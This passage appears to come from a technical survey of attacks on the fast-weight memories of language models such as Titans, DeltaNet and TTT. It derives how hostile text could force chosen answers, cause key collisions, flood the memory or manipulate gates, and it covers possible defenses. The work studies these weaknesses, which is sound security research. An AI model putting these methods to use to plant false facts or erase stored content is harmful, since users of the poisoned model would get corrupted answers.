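Their experiments are a stronger challenge to the idea that the fast weights act as a memory. They retrained three models from scratch: a LaCT language model, a LaCT model that renders scenes from new viewpoints, and ViTTT, an image classifier with fast weights. The memory updates used gradient ascent, so each one worsened the fit between keys and values, yet performance barely changed. The language model's perplexity went from 16.43 to 16.19 and the classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 79.6%, both slight improvements. Reading the memory with the key instead of the query also made little difference. Extra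 gradient steps at inference improved the fit but hurt the models' performance on their tasks.

Hu shows why the result with gradient ascent does not settle whether prediction error decides what trained memories store. In a linear memory with a dot-product loss, descent adds θvkᵀ for each token and ascent subtracts it. If the descent memory starts at M₀ and the ascent memory at −M₀, they remain exact negatives of each other as they process the same text. Flipping the sign of the matrix that processes the memory's output in one model then makes the two models' outputs identical. Hu proves the same for deeper memories whose last layer is linear and has no bias term. Training under ascent could therefore produce a working memory that stores every value with a minus sign. The symmetry doesn't prove that the trained models did this, but their equal performance isn't evidence against it.

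A model that is already trained cannot make that adjustment, which is why reversing the gradient in Hu's fixed checkpoints was so destructive. The symmetry also fails for a plain squared error, because ascent increases the error at a key with every write. In a small eight-class task with that loss, Hu trained models with each kind of update and got 79.5% accuracy with descent and 70.4% with ascent. Ascent was still far more accurate than guessing, so even here outer-loop training made some use of the wrong-signed updates.

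More importantly for an attacker, LaCT and ViTTT both used dot-product losses in these experiments, so their last-layer writes never contained a prediction error. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about models whose writes do contain one. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to Titans but have not tested this. They also simplified the LaCT language model step by step until it was ordinary linear attention, which raised perplexity only from 16.43 to 16.80. Because perplexity and retrieval diverged so much in the Gated DeltaNet-2 test, this small increase doesn't show how much recall the simplified model lost.

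Against a model like LaCT, an attacker would do better to focus on what the text says and which keys it produces than to contradict the memory. In-Place Test-Time Training exposes the content even more directly, because Feng and colleagues build the stored value partly from the tokens that come next, so the attacker's following words help determine it. Targeting a particular question may be harder. Liu and colleagues found that keys and queries occupied visibly different regions in the LaCT rendering model. If language models share this mismatch, a passage worded like the victim's question may not produce a key that matches the question's query.

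### Gradient steps in ordinary models

Most language models have no trained memory, but an operator can still update some of their weights while they process text. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) did this with current open models, taking one gradient step on the next-token loss after every 128 tokens of a book. The steps changed only the output matrices of the feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. The models could attend to only the previous 2,048 tokens. Saka reset the weights for each document.

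Loss fell by 5–8% in models with standard attention. Qwen3-1.7B improved on all 98 books, and on a subset of 20 its loss was 2.92, compared with 3.09 for the unchanged model with the full 32,000 tokens in view. Two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words, improved by 8% and 20% on books. Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B, which have Gated DeltaNet layers, improved by less than 1%. Saka's explanation is that their recurrent memories already adapt in this way, which is plausible, but the Qwen generations also differ in other ways.

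None of this helped the models find facts. On RULER, a retrieval benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B answered 87% of questions correctly with the whole 4,000-token document in view and 40% with only the last 2,048 tokens. After updating its weights on the whole document, it scored 38%. On BABILong, the three scores were 67%, 23% and 23%. Saka concludes that the updates pick up a document's style and vocabulary rather than its facts.

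Saka also tried making the step size grow with surprise, and rejected the idea. On 20 books, a constant step size of 0.001 lowered the loss by 0.171, while two versions of a surprise gate each lowered it by 0.144. The gates averaged about 0.5, so they halved the average step. Interpolating between Saka's results for constant step sizes suggests that halving the step everywhere would lower the loss by about 0.142, so varying it with surprise added almost nothing. Saka notes that the most surprising tokens in court opinions are docket numbers.

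This is limited evidence against writing more when an input is surprising. Badly predicted text already tends to produce a larger gradient, so the result only counts against giving that text extra weight on top of that. The gate also used next-token loss rather than a memory's error on a value. Saka distinguishes these untrained updates from memories like Titans, where the outer loop teaches the model to use what it writes.

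Surprise can be uninformative in trained memories too. Swamynathan (2026), in *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*, found that important early facts did not stand out in a small TTT-Linear model, because a memory that has barely adapted predicts every token badly. Hostile text near the start of a sequence might therefore cause large writes without being unusual.

Saka's attempts to write individual facts show that repetition can store a fact when surprise alone does little. After one gradient step on a new fact, Qwen3-4B recalled it 3% of the time. After 20 passes, it recalled the fact every time in the original wording and half the time when Saka rephrased the question. Writing 30 facts this way also cut the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 86.5% to 48.5%. About 24 of the 38 lost points came from answers that left out the required answer marker, and the rest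 came from worse reasoning. Saka did not test hostile documents, and 20 passes over one sentence only loosely resemble a web page that repeats itself. Still, an attacker would probably find it easier to degrade this kind of system with repeated text than to plant a fact in it with one surprising sentence.

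## Choosing inputs that cause large writes

An attacker who can add a passage to the text must first decide what the passage should do to the memory. Let M be the memory before the passage and M′ the memory after it. The simplest aim is to choose tokens that maximise the total change

‖M′ − M‖.

An attacker who expects a particular question would care more about

‖(M′ − M)q‖,

which is the change in what the memory returns for that question's query q. To plant a chosen answer v\*, the attacker would make ‖M′q − v\*‖ as small as possible.

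### A large write can do little damage

When the key has length 1, a delta-rule write changes the answer to a query by the size of the write, θ‖e‖, times the overlap |kᵀq| between the key and the query. An attack that causes a larger write can therefore change the answer less than one that causes a smaller write, if its key overlaps less with the query.

Suppose a memory has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.2), θ = 0.5, and no value is longer than 1. The memory returns (1, 0) for the key (1, 0) and (0, 0.2) for the key (0, 1). The largest possible write pairs the key (1, 0) with the value (−1, 0). The error is (−2, 0), so the write has size 1. If the victim then queries the memory with (0, 1), the answer is still (0, 0.2), because that query has no overlap with the key. If the attacker instead pairs the key (0, 1) with the value (1, 0), the write is only about half as large, but it changes the victim's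 answer to (0.5, 0.1), which is mostly the attacker's value.

An attacker generally causes the largest error by choosing the key for which the memory returns its longest answer and pairing it with a value that points the opposite way. However, the victim may never ask about anything stored near that key. In 128 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.09, so an error of length 2 under a random key changes an answer by about 0.18θ. An error of length 0.2 under the exact key for that answer changes it by 0.2θ. Trained keys aren't random, so real overlaps could be larger.

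Aiming for a large write makes more sense when the attacker doesn't know the question. If queries were spread evenly over all directions, writes of a given size would do the same average squared damage whatever their key, so the largest write would do the most. But if queries cluster, a smaller write whose key points in a direction many of them share could do more harm. An attacker with a copy of the model could look for such directions by running ordinary questions through it.

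Changing what the memory returns may not change what the model says. Di Nepi and colleagues found that updating a Titans memory was not enough for meaningful learning at test time when the rest of the model stayed frozen. An attacker might therefore optimise the probability of a wrong final answer directly, but the search could then find an input that works through attention and barely changes the memory. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) uses a control that would separate the two routes. It lets the model read each chunk of its own generated text but discards the weight update the chunk caused. If a hostile passage did just as much harm under this control, the attack would not be working through the memory.

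### One pair can force any answer in a simple memory

The closest proved result concerns linear attention. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) studied models that read example pairs of inputs and numbers, then predict the number for a new input. A trained one-layer linear-attention model effectively does this with one gradient step, which is the additive write. Anwar and colleagues proved that an attacker can make this model output any number by replacing any one example with a chosen pair.

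The reason is simple. In an additive memory, a pair (k, v) contributes θv(kᵀq) to the answer. If the other pairs contribute a, the attacker solves for the value that makes up the difference:

v = (v\* − a) / (θkᵀq)

This works whenever the key and query overlap at all. The same argument carries over to the delta rule. If the hostile pair is the last one written, the value

v = Mk + (v\* − Mq) / (θkᵀq)

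makes the memory return exactly v\*. Error correction doesn't prevent the attack, since the attacker can allow for it.

The formula also shows why the attack is hard in a language model. With θ = 0.01 and a key equal to the query, v must overshoot by 100 times the gap between the current answer and the desired one. In the regression task the attacker can choose any number, but in a language model they would have to find text that produces that value. The attacker also has to know the query and everything else in the memory.

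Anwar and colleagues also attacked transformers with ordinary attention. The formula made the transformers' predictions worse but did not produce the chosen number. A gradient search did produce it, often by altering the input of a single example. When the search altered only the numbers, it usually had to change several examples. Longer prompts weakened the attack when the number of hostile examples was fixed, but not when their proportion was fixed.

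*On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (2025) gives a related explanation for this dilution. The best step size for a model trained on n examples is roughly proportional to 1/n, so a few hostile examples have little effect on the model. The paper's theory also predicts that deeper transformers resist such examples better, whereas Anwar and colleagues found no consistent benefit from depth.

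Nobody appears to have published a search for text that maximises writes in Titans or test-time-training layers. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, found short phrases that erase information from Mamba, a recurrent model without a delta-rule memory. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) attacks image classifiers that update their weights during use.

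### Why the search is difficult

The attacker can compute how the objective would change if a token's vector moved slightly, but each token must use one of a fixed set of vectors. Titans has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, which allows around 10⁹⁰ passages of 20 tokens, too many to test individually. A practical search would use this gradient to choose candidate replacements and then test them. *SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) describes a gradient-based attack on Mamba's memory, so the fixed vocabulary probably doesn't rule out this approach.

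Images are easier to optimise because pixels can change by small amounts. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) reports images that still influence a model after it can no longer attend to them. With the conversation text held fixed, the attack worked only when the model had built its cache from the hostile image. Adversarial images did not have this lasting effect by default, so the attack had to optimise for it. The KV cache is part of attention, but the result suggests that an attack on a fast-weight memory should also optimise for the input's effect on the answer to a later question, not just its effect during the write.

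The attacker is also constrained because keys and values come from the same token vector. In Titans, the matrix that produces keys is square. If it is invertible, and if one ignores the convolution and the activation function, choosing a key's direction fixes the direction of the token vector, and therefore of the value. The attacker wants the victim's key with a different value, which a single token then can't provide. The short convolutions help the attacker because they mix neighbouring tokens into the key and the value separately. In later layers, attention or earlier memories can also combine a name in one part of a sentence with a number in another.

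The activation function also limits how far an input can contradict the memory. Behrouz and colleagues use SiLU, which multiplies a number by its sigmoid and never returns less than about −0.28. If SiLU is the last step in producing values, an attacker can't produce the exact opposite of (0.6, 0.8). The most negative value available is (−0.28, −0.28), which gives an error of length 1.39 instead of 2. But SiLU has no upper limit, so it doesn't rule out unusually long positive values.

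A trained gate may also give unusual input a small step size. *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses a one-layer Mamba trained on prompts in which some examples are corrupted. The model learns to suppress these examples, and its predictions can stay accurate even when nearly all the examples in a prompt are corrupted. Linear attention without the gate stays accurate only when fewer than half are corrupted. The paper's guarantee covers new corruptions only if they combine patterns from training. A gate trained on typographical errors and spam therefore offers no proven protection against text optimised to get past it.

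In a deep model, replacing a token also changes the inputs to later layers. A token that enlarges the write in layer 3 may move the key in layer 20 away from the victim's query. The attacker would also have to find out which of its many memories the model uses to answer the question.

### Access to the weights

An attacker who has the weights can calculate all of this, including the gradients of gradients that the memory's updates require. The attacker doesn't know the rest of the victim's text, so they could run the search over many plausible surrounding documents and keep passages that work in most of them.

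An attacker who sees only outputs has much less information, because they can't observe the write or the memory, and a failed attempt doesn't show whether the key, the value or the gate was at fault. They can develop the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, which isn't necessary if the target's weights are public. In Anwar and colleagues' experiments, attacks transferred well between transformers with three or six layers but poorly between larger ones, even when the models differed only in their random seed. These were small regression models, so the finding may not hold for language models. If it does, a copy of Titans trained by the attacker would be a poor substitute for Google's, even with the right architecture.

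An attacker who sees only a model's outputs can attack some other kinds of memory. *ER-MIA* (2026) describes such attacks on assistants that store past conversations as text and retrieve entries by similarity. A plausible false statement on the right subject can work against these assistants without gradients. It might also work on a fast-weight memory if similar sentences produce similar keys, and it would be a sensible baseline for more elaborate searches.

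### Repetition stops being surprising

Suppose the same pair arrives repeatedly, its key has length 1, and the model updates after every token. Each write adds θe to what the memory returns for that key, so the error shrinks from e to (1 − θ)e. After r copies, the remaining error is

(1 − θ)ʳe

and the sizes of all the writes add up to

[1 − (1 − θ)ʳ]‖e‖.

This total never exceeds ‖e‖, however often the attacker repeats the input. An additive memory has no such limit, because r copies write rθ‖v‖.

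The step size θ determines how soon the limit matters. With θ = 0.5, ten copies leave 0.1% of the error. With θ = 0.01, which is within the range of medians that Hu measured in trained TTT-Linear models, a hundred copies still leave 37%. The limit doesn't protect the victim, because the writes stop growing only once the memory returns exactly the attacker's value.

Hu works out what happens when a text states a fact r times and then contradicts it r times under the same key. Starting from an empty memory, the plain delta rule ends up returning

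(1 − p)(p v_old + v_new), where p = (1 − θ)ʳ.

The newer value always has more weight, but not much more when steps are small. With θ = 0.01 and r = 10, the old value keeps 90% of the weight of the new one. With r = 100, it keeps 37%. At small step sizes, how often a claim appears matters more than whether it comes last. If the text states the true fact once and then the false one five times, the false value gets about five times the weight of the true one.

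Like the earlier counts of identical writes, these formulas are only a rough guide to trained TTT models. Those models update in chunks, so the errors for all copies within a chunk are computed from the same starting memory and don't shrink until the next chunk begins. Repeated sentences also rarely produce identical keys, because earlier layers mix in the surrounding text, which differs between copies.

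An attacker who wants the writes to stay large has to vary the input. Suppose the text alternates between a value v of length 1 and its opposite −v, always under the same key. The memory settles into a cycle in which each error has length 2/(2 − θ). For θ = 0.5, each write has size 2/3, so a hundred of them add up to about 67, while repeating v alone would write at most 1 in total to an empty memory. But the memory's output only swings between v/3 and −v/3, because most of the writing undoes earlier writing. Whatever the victim had stored under that key fades by a factor of 1 − θ per token, but repeating a single value would erase it just as fast. To damage more of the memory, the attacker needs to use different keys, not more strongly opposed values under the same key.

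### Ordinary text can be surprising too

Rare names, random strings and changes of topic cause high loss in a model whose inner loop uses next-token loss, such as the one Tandon and colleagues built. Swamynathan hid random digits in stories as a memory test. Each digit was equally likely, so even a perfect predictor would average a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, per digit. EM-LLM, a system mentioned in *Worth Remembering* (2026), divides long text into events using a threshold on next-token surprise.

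Text that is hard to predict does not necessarily cause large writes in a key-value memory. In the first layer, ignoring the convolution, every 7 produces the same key and value. The memory soon learns that pair, even if the position of the next 7 is unpredictable. A rare name is more likely to cause a large write there because its key is new. In later layers, the vectors also carry context, so a random string could cause large writes again. Write sizes on these kinds of text would be easy to measure, and an attack study would need those measurements to determine how large a write must be to look abnormal.

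Surprise carries some useful information. In *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention*, Cui (2026) kept exact copies of the tokens that caused the largest writes, which worked better than keeping the most recent tokens. Error size alone was a worse guide than error times step size, which suggests that the learned step size adds information that surprise lacks. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, Mouchon (2026) tested a surprise score on images, and it ranked a new category above a familiar one 93–100% of the time. This is good evidence that surprise detects novelty, but the test did not involve deciding which new images were worth remembering.

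Swamynathan's results show that an input's novelty can be a poor measure of its importance. A filter based on the memory's error kept 0–1% of the digits when they appeared a tenth of the way into the text, and at best 49–66% when they appeared in the middle, even though the digits were equally important in both places. The model had only 15.8 million parameters, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models.

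Google's own examples show the same difficulty. Behrouz and colleagues want the memory to prioritise the banana peel in the financial report but not to overreact to a typo in a long document, and both can produce a large error. A passkey and a tracking number in a page footer may both be random digits, and only a later question makes one of them important. If two inputs produce the same key, value and gate settings, the memory writes the same thing for both, whether they are true, useful or hostile.

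The gate in *AURA* (2026), a memory for robots, uses more than surprise. It also takes in a summary of the current camera frame and what the robot last retrieved, and its training penalises writing too often. Extra context could help a language model discount text from an untrusted page, but it can't reveal how an input will matter later. Text stores have the same problem. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark for those stores that excludes attacks on weights, finds that filters can catch entries that are visibly malicious when they arrive. Filters miss entries that look plausible on their own and do harm only in combination or when a later request triggers them, unless they are strict enough to block harmless information too.

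## Limited capacity, key collisions and overwriting

An attacker who can't produce the victim's exact key can still damage the value stored under that key, because every write changes the same matrix. The damage depends on how many associations the matrix has room for and how much their keys overlap.

### How many associations fit in a matrix

A matrix memory M with d-dimensional keys can hold at most d exact associations (Mk = v) with freely chosen values. Suppose M already returns chosen values for d linearly independent keys, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Any further key is a weighted sum of these d keys, so M must return the same weighted sum of their values. In two dimensions, for example, if M returns v₁ for (1, 0) and v₂ for (0, 1), it must return 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ for (0.6, 0.8). *ATLAS* (2025) proves a limit of this order for matrix memories trained on the squared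 error. In a Qwen3.5 head, d is 128.

This limit describes the best possible matrix. A DeltaNet layer writes each pair once, as it arrives, so it reaches the limit only in special cases, such as perpendicular keys with θ = 1.

A language model chooses among a limited set of tokens, so it may not need the exact value. It can be enough for the right value to score higher than the alternatives. In *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked out how many key-value pairs a d × d matrix can hold by this standard. They score each of the n stored values by its dot product with the memory's output, and the right value must score highest for every key. The keys and values are independent random vectors with Gaussian components. For large d, a suitable matrix almost certainly exists if d² is somewhat above 2n ln n, and almost certainly doesn't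 if d² is somewhat below it.

A rough calculation explains this formula. The right value scores about 1. The other candidates get random scores with a standard deviation of about √n/d, and the largest of n such scores is about √(2 ln n) times the standard deviation. The right value no longer scores highest when this largest random score, √(2n ln n)/d, reaches 1, or d² = 2n ln n.

Barnfield and colleagues also give a formula for a weaker standard, where the right value only has to rank near the top for almost all keys. This could still be useful if later layers refine the answer. Setting d = 128 in their formulas gives these approximate counts:

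| What the memory must do | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Return every value exactly | 128 |
| Rank the right value first, using the plain sum of vkᵀ | At least 350 |
| Rank the right value first, using the best possible matrix | 1,160 |
| Rank the right value in the top 1% | At least 2,000 |
| Rank the right value in the top 10% | At least 4,000 |

All rows but the first come from results for very large d, and Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a sizeable correction at finite sizes. Finding the best matrix also requires seeing all the pairs at once, so a model that reads them one at a time will probably hold fewer. According to *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026), published capacity results measure different things, so their counts can't be compared directly.

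Going by the table, filling a memory past 128 pairs makes its answers inexact but not necessarily wrong, so a flooding attack may have to write well over 128 pairs to cause wrong answers.

Memories with several layers should hold more. *ATLAS* states a bound for them that grows with the product of the key and value dimensions. However, the bound still requires linearly independent keys, and at most d keys can be linearly independent in d dimensions, so it doesn't give a usable count of what these memories can hold.

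### One write under an overlapping key

A single write is enough to cause a key collision. If the new key and a stored key both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is c, a write with error e shifts the stored answer by θce. This follows from the earlier formula for a write's effect on other answers.

For example, suppose M returns (1, 0) for the victim's key (1, 0) and zero for the unused key (0, 1). The attacker writes (−1, 0) under the key (0.6, 0.8) with θ = 0.5. M currently returns (0.6, 0) for that key, so the error is (−1.6, 0). The cosine between the attacker's key and the victim's is 0.6, so the first component of the victim's stored answer changes by 0.5 × 0.6 × (−1.6) = −0.48, from 1 to 0.52, although the attacker never used the victim's key. The write also makes M return (−0.64, 0) for the unused key.

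If the attacker repeats the write, the error at the attacker's key shrinks towards zero and the victim's answer approaches 1 − 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.04. In this case, enough repetitions with a fairly similar key remove nearly all of the stored value.

If the memory contains only the victim's pair, the answer after one write is

(1 − θc²)v_old + θc v_new.

When keys overlap weakly, contamination is a bigger problem than erasure, because the old value shrinks in proportion to c² while the new value is mixed in proportion to c. With θ = 1 and c = 0.1, the old value loses 1% of its length, and 10% of the new value appears in the answer.

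The delta rule can't always resolve collisions, even in harmless text. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) constructs a sequence of three pairs with overlapping keys, where the first answer is "no" and the next two are "yes". In linear attention, the first "no" dominates the readouts for the later keys, so both later answers are wrong. DeltaNet gets both later answers right but loses the first, and Gated DeltaNet can't get all three right either. The example shows that a later contradiction can overwrite an earlier answer even if their keys don't match exactly. It uses chosen vectors, so it doesn't show how often trained models produce such keys.

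### Flooding the memory with many keys

An attacker who doesn't know which key matters can write under many of them. To see how much old content survives, rearrange the delta rule as

M ← M(I − θkkᵀ) + θvkᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is what remains of the old memory, and the second is new content. If k is equally likely to point in any direction, kkᵀ averages to I/d. Each write then multiplies the old content by 1 − θ/d on average, so after n writes with independent random keys, the expected share of an old readout that remains is

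(1 − θ/d)ⁿ.

With d = 128 and θ = 1, 128 random writes leave about 37% of the old value. An attacker who knows the key can erase it completely with a single write under that key.

An attacker who can choose keys freely can also erase the memory more effectively than with random keys. With θ = 1, writing once under each of 128 perpendicular keys erases the whole memory, because together these keys cover every direction.

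The formula gives only how much of the old value remains. If the new values have length 1 and random directions, the new content in the victim's answer has a typical length of 0.80 after 128 writes, so it is larger than the remaining 37% of the old value. But the right value may still rank first, since the new content rarely points towards any one wrong candidate. By a rough estimate, the right value would have about even odds of ranking first against 1,000 unrelated candidates after 180 writes.

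A small step size slows the erasure. With θ = 0.01, it takes almost 9,000 random writes to halve an old value. However, a single write with that step size stores only 1% of a fact's value. For small θ, n random writes add noise of length about θ√(n/d), while the fact contributes about θ. The two are equal after d writes, whatever the step size. Small steps therefore protect a fact better if the text repeated it many times, or if it received an unusually large step, than if the text mentioned it once.

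These formulas assume that the attacker's tokens receive the same θ as the victim's and that no forgetting gate causes further loss of old content.

### What correlated keys change

Trained keys don't point in random directions, and their correlations can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose a flood uses keys spread evenly over only 16 of the 128 dimensions. Each write multiplies old content under a key within those dimensions by 1 − θ/16. With θ = 1, about 36% of it remains after 16 writes, and 0.03% after 128. A fact whose key is perpendicular to all 16 dimensions loses nothing. If similar subjects produce similar keys, text on the same subject as the victim's fact may therefore do much more damage than unrelated text of the same length.

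*TANSAR* (2026) measured how correlated keys affect an additive memory by comparing random keys with simulated "semantic" keys, whose average absolute cosine was only 0.047. With 1,024 dimensions, typical interference reached half the length of a stored value after 257 random keys but only 58 semantic ones. Centring the semantic keys raised that number to 101, so part of the interference came from a direction that most of them shared. Even a small average overlap can therefore use up a memory's capacity several times as fast. The experiment did not use keys from a trained language model, and the delta rule would have removed some of this interference.

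A shared direction also lets an attacker's writes add up. Suppose each hostile key has a cosine of 0.3 with the victim's key, and each write pushes towards the same false value with θ = 0.01 and an error of length 1. A hundred writes could shift the victim's answer by up to 0.3, though less if the errors shrink as the memory learns the value. With random keys in 128 dimensions, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.009. Repeating one claim in many wordings could therefore be much more effective than flooding the memory with random text.

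Matching the victim's key closely still gives the attacker far more control. In Hu's simulation of noisy keys, the delta rule's replacement score was 0.95 when each key had a cosine of about 0.98 with the original, compared with 0.38 at a cosine of 0.66. Researchers could test how realistic these attacks are by measuring the cosines between keys for paraphrases and related sentences in any released delta-rule model.

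### Overload without an attacker

Needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which a model has to find one fact hidden in a long text, show how well a memory retains information while processing a large amount of harmless text. In 2025, Behrouz and colleagues published the following accuracies for the version of the test on which the older recurrent models did worst. All the models were trained on texts of about 4,000 tokens.

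| Model | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 78.8% | 28.0% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| DeltaNet | 46.2% | 20.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Mamba2 | 42.2% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Titans, memory without attention | 90.4% | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Titans, memory as a context | 98.2% | 98.2% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

TTT and DeltaNet correct errors but have no forgetting gate, while Mamba2 has a forgetting gate but writes additively. Behrouz and colleagues attribute Titans' lead to its combination of forgetting, momentum and a deeper memory. In their ablations on a long-context test, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 85.3% when a matrix replaced the deeper memory network, to 85.6% without forgetting and to 87.1% without momentum. The deeper memory therefore seems to help, but so do forgetting and momentum, which don't increase capacity.

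Newer tests show that matrix memories still overload. In *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 1.5 billion parameters on texts of 8,000 tokens. Without attention layers, Gated DeltaNet found a fact hidden in natural text 96.0% of the time at 4,000 tokens, 45.6% at 8,000 and 17.8% at 16,000. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the models and training differ. This comparison and the two other 2026 comparisons discussed below did not include Titans, so its lead over current matrix memories is unknown.

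When the filler was repeated noise sentences instead of natural text, the same Gated DeltaNet model scored 100%, 100% and 99.2% at the three lengths. We would expect this if repeated sentences soon stop causing large writes. The two tests may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that an attacker could evict content from a delta-rule memory more effectively with varied text than with repeated text.

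The score of 96.0% at 4,000 tokens also shows that trained models don't write every token with θ = 1 under a random key. If they did, 1,000 tokens would leave only 0.04% of an old value. Ordinary filler must cause small writes or get keys that overlap little with the hidden fact's key. An attacker would need text that defeats this learned protection, so a long harmless passage is a weak substitute for an attack.

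Some hybrids appear to make little use of their recurrent memory in these tests. Hartl and colleagues combined each kind of memory with attention over the most recent 2,048 tokens. On the repeated-noise test, the hybrid with Gated DeltaNet scored 51.8%, 26.6% and 12.6% as the text got longer, close to the share of the text that the attention window covered. The model without attention scored nearly 100%. In such a hybrid, an attack on the memory might change few answers, because the model has barely learned to retrieve facts from it. These results don't apply directly to Qwen3.5 or Kimi Linear, whose attention layers cover the whole text.

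### Separate gates for erasing and writing

In the delta rule, θ controls both how much old content a write removes and how much new content it adds. Gated DeltaNet-2, the model that Hatamizadeh and colleagues used to test the value of error correction, separates the two. If M̄ is the memory after fading, the update is

M ← M̄ + (w ⊙ v − M̄(b ⊙ k))kᵀ

The erase gate b contains a number between 0 and 1 for each component of the key, and the write gate w contains one for each component of the value. The model computes both gates from the current token. It can add a value without removing the old one by setting b to zero, or remove an old value without adding a new one by setting w to zero.

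On the test with several competing keys, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 37.8% at 4,000 tokens and Gated DeltaNet scored 27.8%. Most of the benefit seems to come from the erase gate. When Hatamizadeh and colleagues replaced the components of b with their average, accuracy fell to 30.6%, but doing the same to w only lowered it to 35.2%. Gated DeltaNet-2 did worse when the value was hard to guess, scoring 31.8% at 4,000 tokens compared with 60.6% for Gated DeltaNet.

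Other researchers found smaller gains or none. When Hartl and colleagues trained both designs, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 26.6% on the multiple-key test at 4,000 tokens and Gated DeltaNet scored 28.0%. On a fact hidden in natural text at that length, Gated DeltaNet-2 scored 72.8% and Gated DeltaNet scored 96.0%. The longer training texts may explain part of the difference, but it isn't clear that separate gates reliably reduce interference, even without an attacker.

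The equation also shows that the gates don't remove collisions. A write still shifts the answer under another key by the bracketed vector times the cosine between the keys, and the gates change only that vector. The gates could also help an attacker evict stored content, because a token with a high erase gate and a low write gate removes it without leaving a new value behind. The filler in the benchmarks wasn't chosen for its gates or keys, so the results don't show whether an attacker can find such tokens.

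### Writes weighted by uncertainty

The delta rule has no record of how well earlier text supports a stored value. Bui, Huang and Ying (2026), in *Kalman Delta Networks*, add one using the Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements. In their simplest version, each memory keeps a number p for its uncertainty, and the step size for a key of length 1 is

θ = p / (r + p)

where r is the model's estimate of how noisy the current value is. The uncertainty shrinks after each write and grows again to allow for change over time.

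Suppose the same key keeps arriving, with r = 1 and an uncertainty that starts at 1 and does not grow between writes. The exact filter uses a step size of 1/2 for the first value, 1/3 for the second and 1/11 for the tenth. If nine true statements come before a false one, the false one moves the stored answer only 1/11 of the way towards its own value. A plain delta rule with θ = 1/2 would move it halfway.

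The exact filter tracks a full matrix of uncertainties, which requires too much computation, so Bui and colleagues tested a version with one uncertainty value for each key component. At 1.3 billion parameters and without attention, this version found a fact in 4,000 tokens of natural text 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.2% for Kimi Delta Attention. With several competing keys, the scores were 33.8% and 26.6%. The simplest version, with a single uncertainty value per memory, scored only 23.4% on the second test. Tracking uncertainty in enough detail therefore seems to help retrieval.

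However, the writes in this model are large. Bui and colleagues measured the fraction of the error that each write removes at its own key. In a 750-million-parameter model with their main experimental settings, the average on ordinary web text was 0.826. One token with a well-matched key might therefore replace most of a stored value, whereas Hu's much smaller medians suggest that TTT-Linear would need many repetitions. The losses and models differ, but the contrast shows that the general form of the update isn't enough to judge how many repetitions an attack needs.

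Uncertainty weighting has other weaknesses. The step size doesn't depend on the size of the error, so an absurd value gets the same step size as a plausible one if r is the same. The model computes r from the token, so an attacker could look for text that the model treats as reliable (low r). With p = 0.1, reducing r from 1 to 0.01 raises the step size from 0.09 to 0.91. If an attacker repeats a false claim before the true one appears, the memory could also protect the false claim as if it were a well-supported fact.

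If a memory tracks uncertainty by component, a flood of writes might stop it from accepting new facts, as well as damaging old ones. Writes under many keys lower the uncertainty of the components those keys share, which makes later writes through the same components smaller. This is a conjecture from the equations, and growth in the uncertainty between writes would counteract the effect. Bui and colleagues tested ordinary and synthetic text, but not text designed to manipulate r or p.

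### Kronecker-structured writes

Hartl and colleagues change what the write corrects. Their Kronecker delta rule doesn't compare the whole value vector with the memory's answer. It corrects only the score vᵀMk, which measures how strongly the memory associates the key with that value:

M ← M − θ(vᵀMk − τ)vkᵀ

The target τ is the score the association should have, for example 1 to store it or 0 to delete it. If the memory holds another pair (k_s, v_s), the write changes that pair's score by

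−θ(vᵀMk − τ)(v_sᵀv)(kᵀk_s).

The change is zero if either the keys or the values are perpendicular. Under the ordinary delta rule, perpendicular keys protect a stored pair but perpendicular values don't. A 128 × 128 matrix can hold up to 16,384 independent scores exactly, but each score is a single number, not a freely chosen value vector.

The collision example shows the limits of this protection. Suppose the attacker again writes under the key (0.6, 0.8) with θ = 0.5, but chooses the value (0, 1). The victim's answer of (1, 0) becomes (0.82, 0.3) under the delta rule and (1, 0.3) under the Kronecker rule with τ = 1. The Kronecker rule preserves the old value but adds as much of the new one as the delta rule does. If the attacker chooses (−1, 0), as before, both rules reduce the answer to (0.52, 0), because the Kronecker rule offers no extra protection when the old and new values lie along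 the same line.

Legitimate corrections also become harder. If a new value arrives under the same key and is perpendicular to the old value, the rule adds it without removing the old value, and the memory returns their sum. An attacker may be unable to remove the true value this way, but could still make the answer ambiguous. The full model, KronLSTM, also has forgetting, erase and write gates, which could change the outcome.

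In natural text, KronLSTM usually did better than Gated DeltaNet. For the hardest single fact, it scored 73.4% to Gated DeltaNet's 54.8% at 4,000 tokens, and 20.4% to 13.0% at 8,000. But for an easier fact at 16,000 tokens, it scored slightly lower, at 16.0% to 17.8%.

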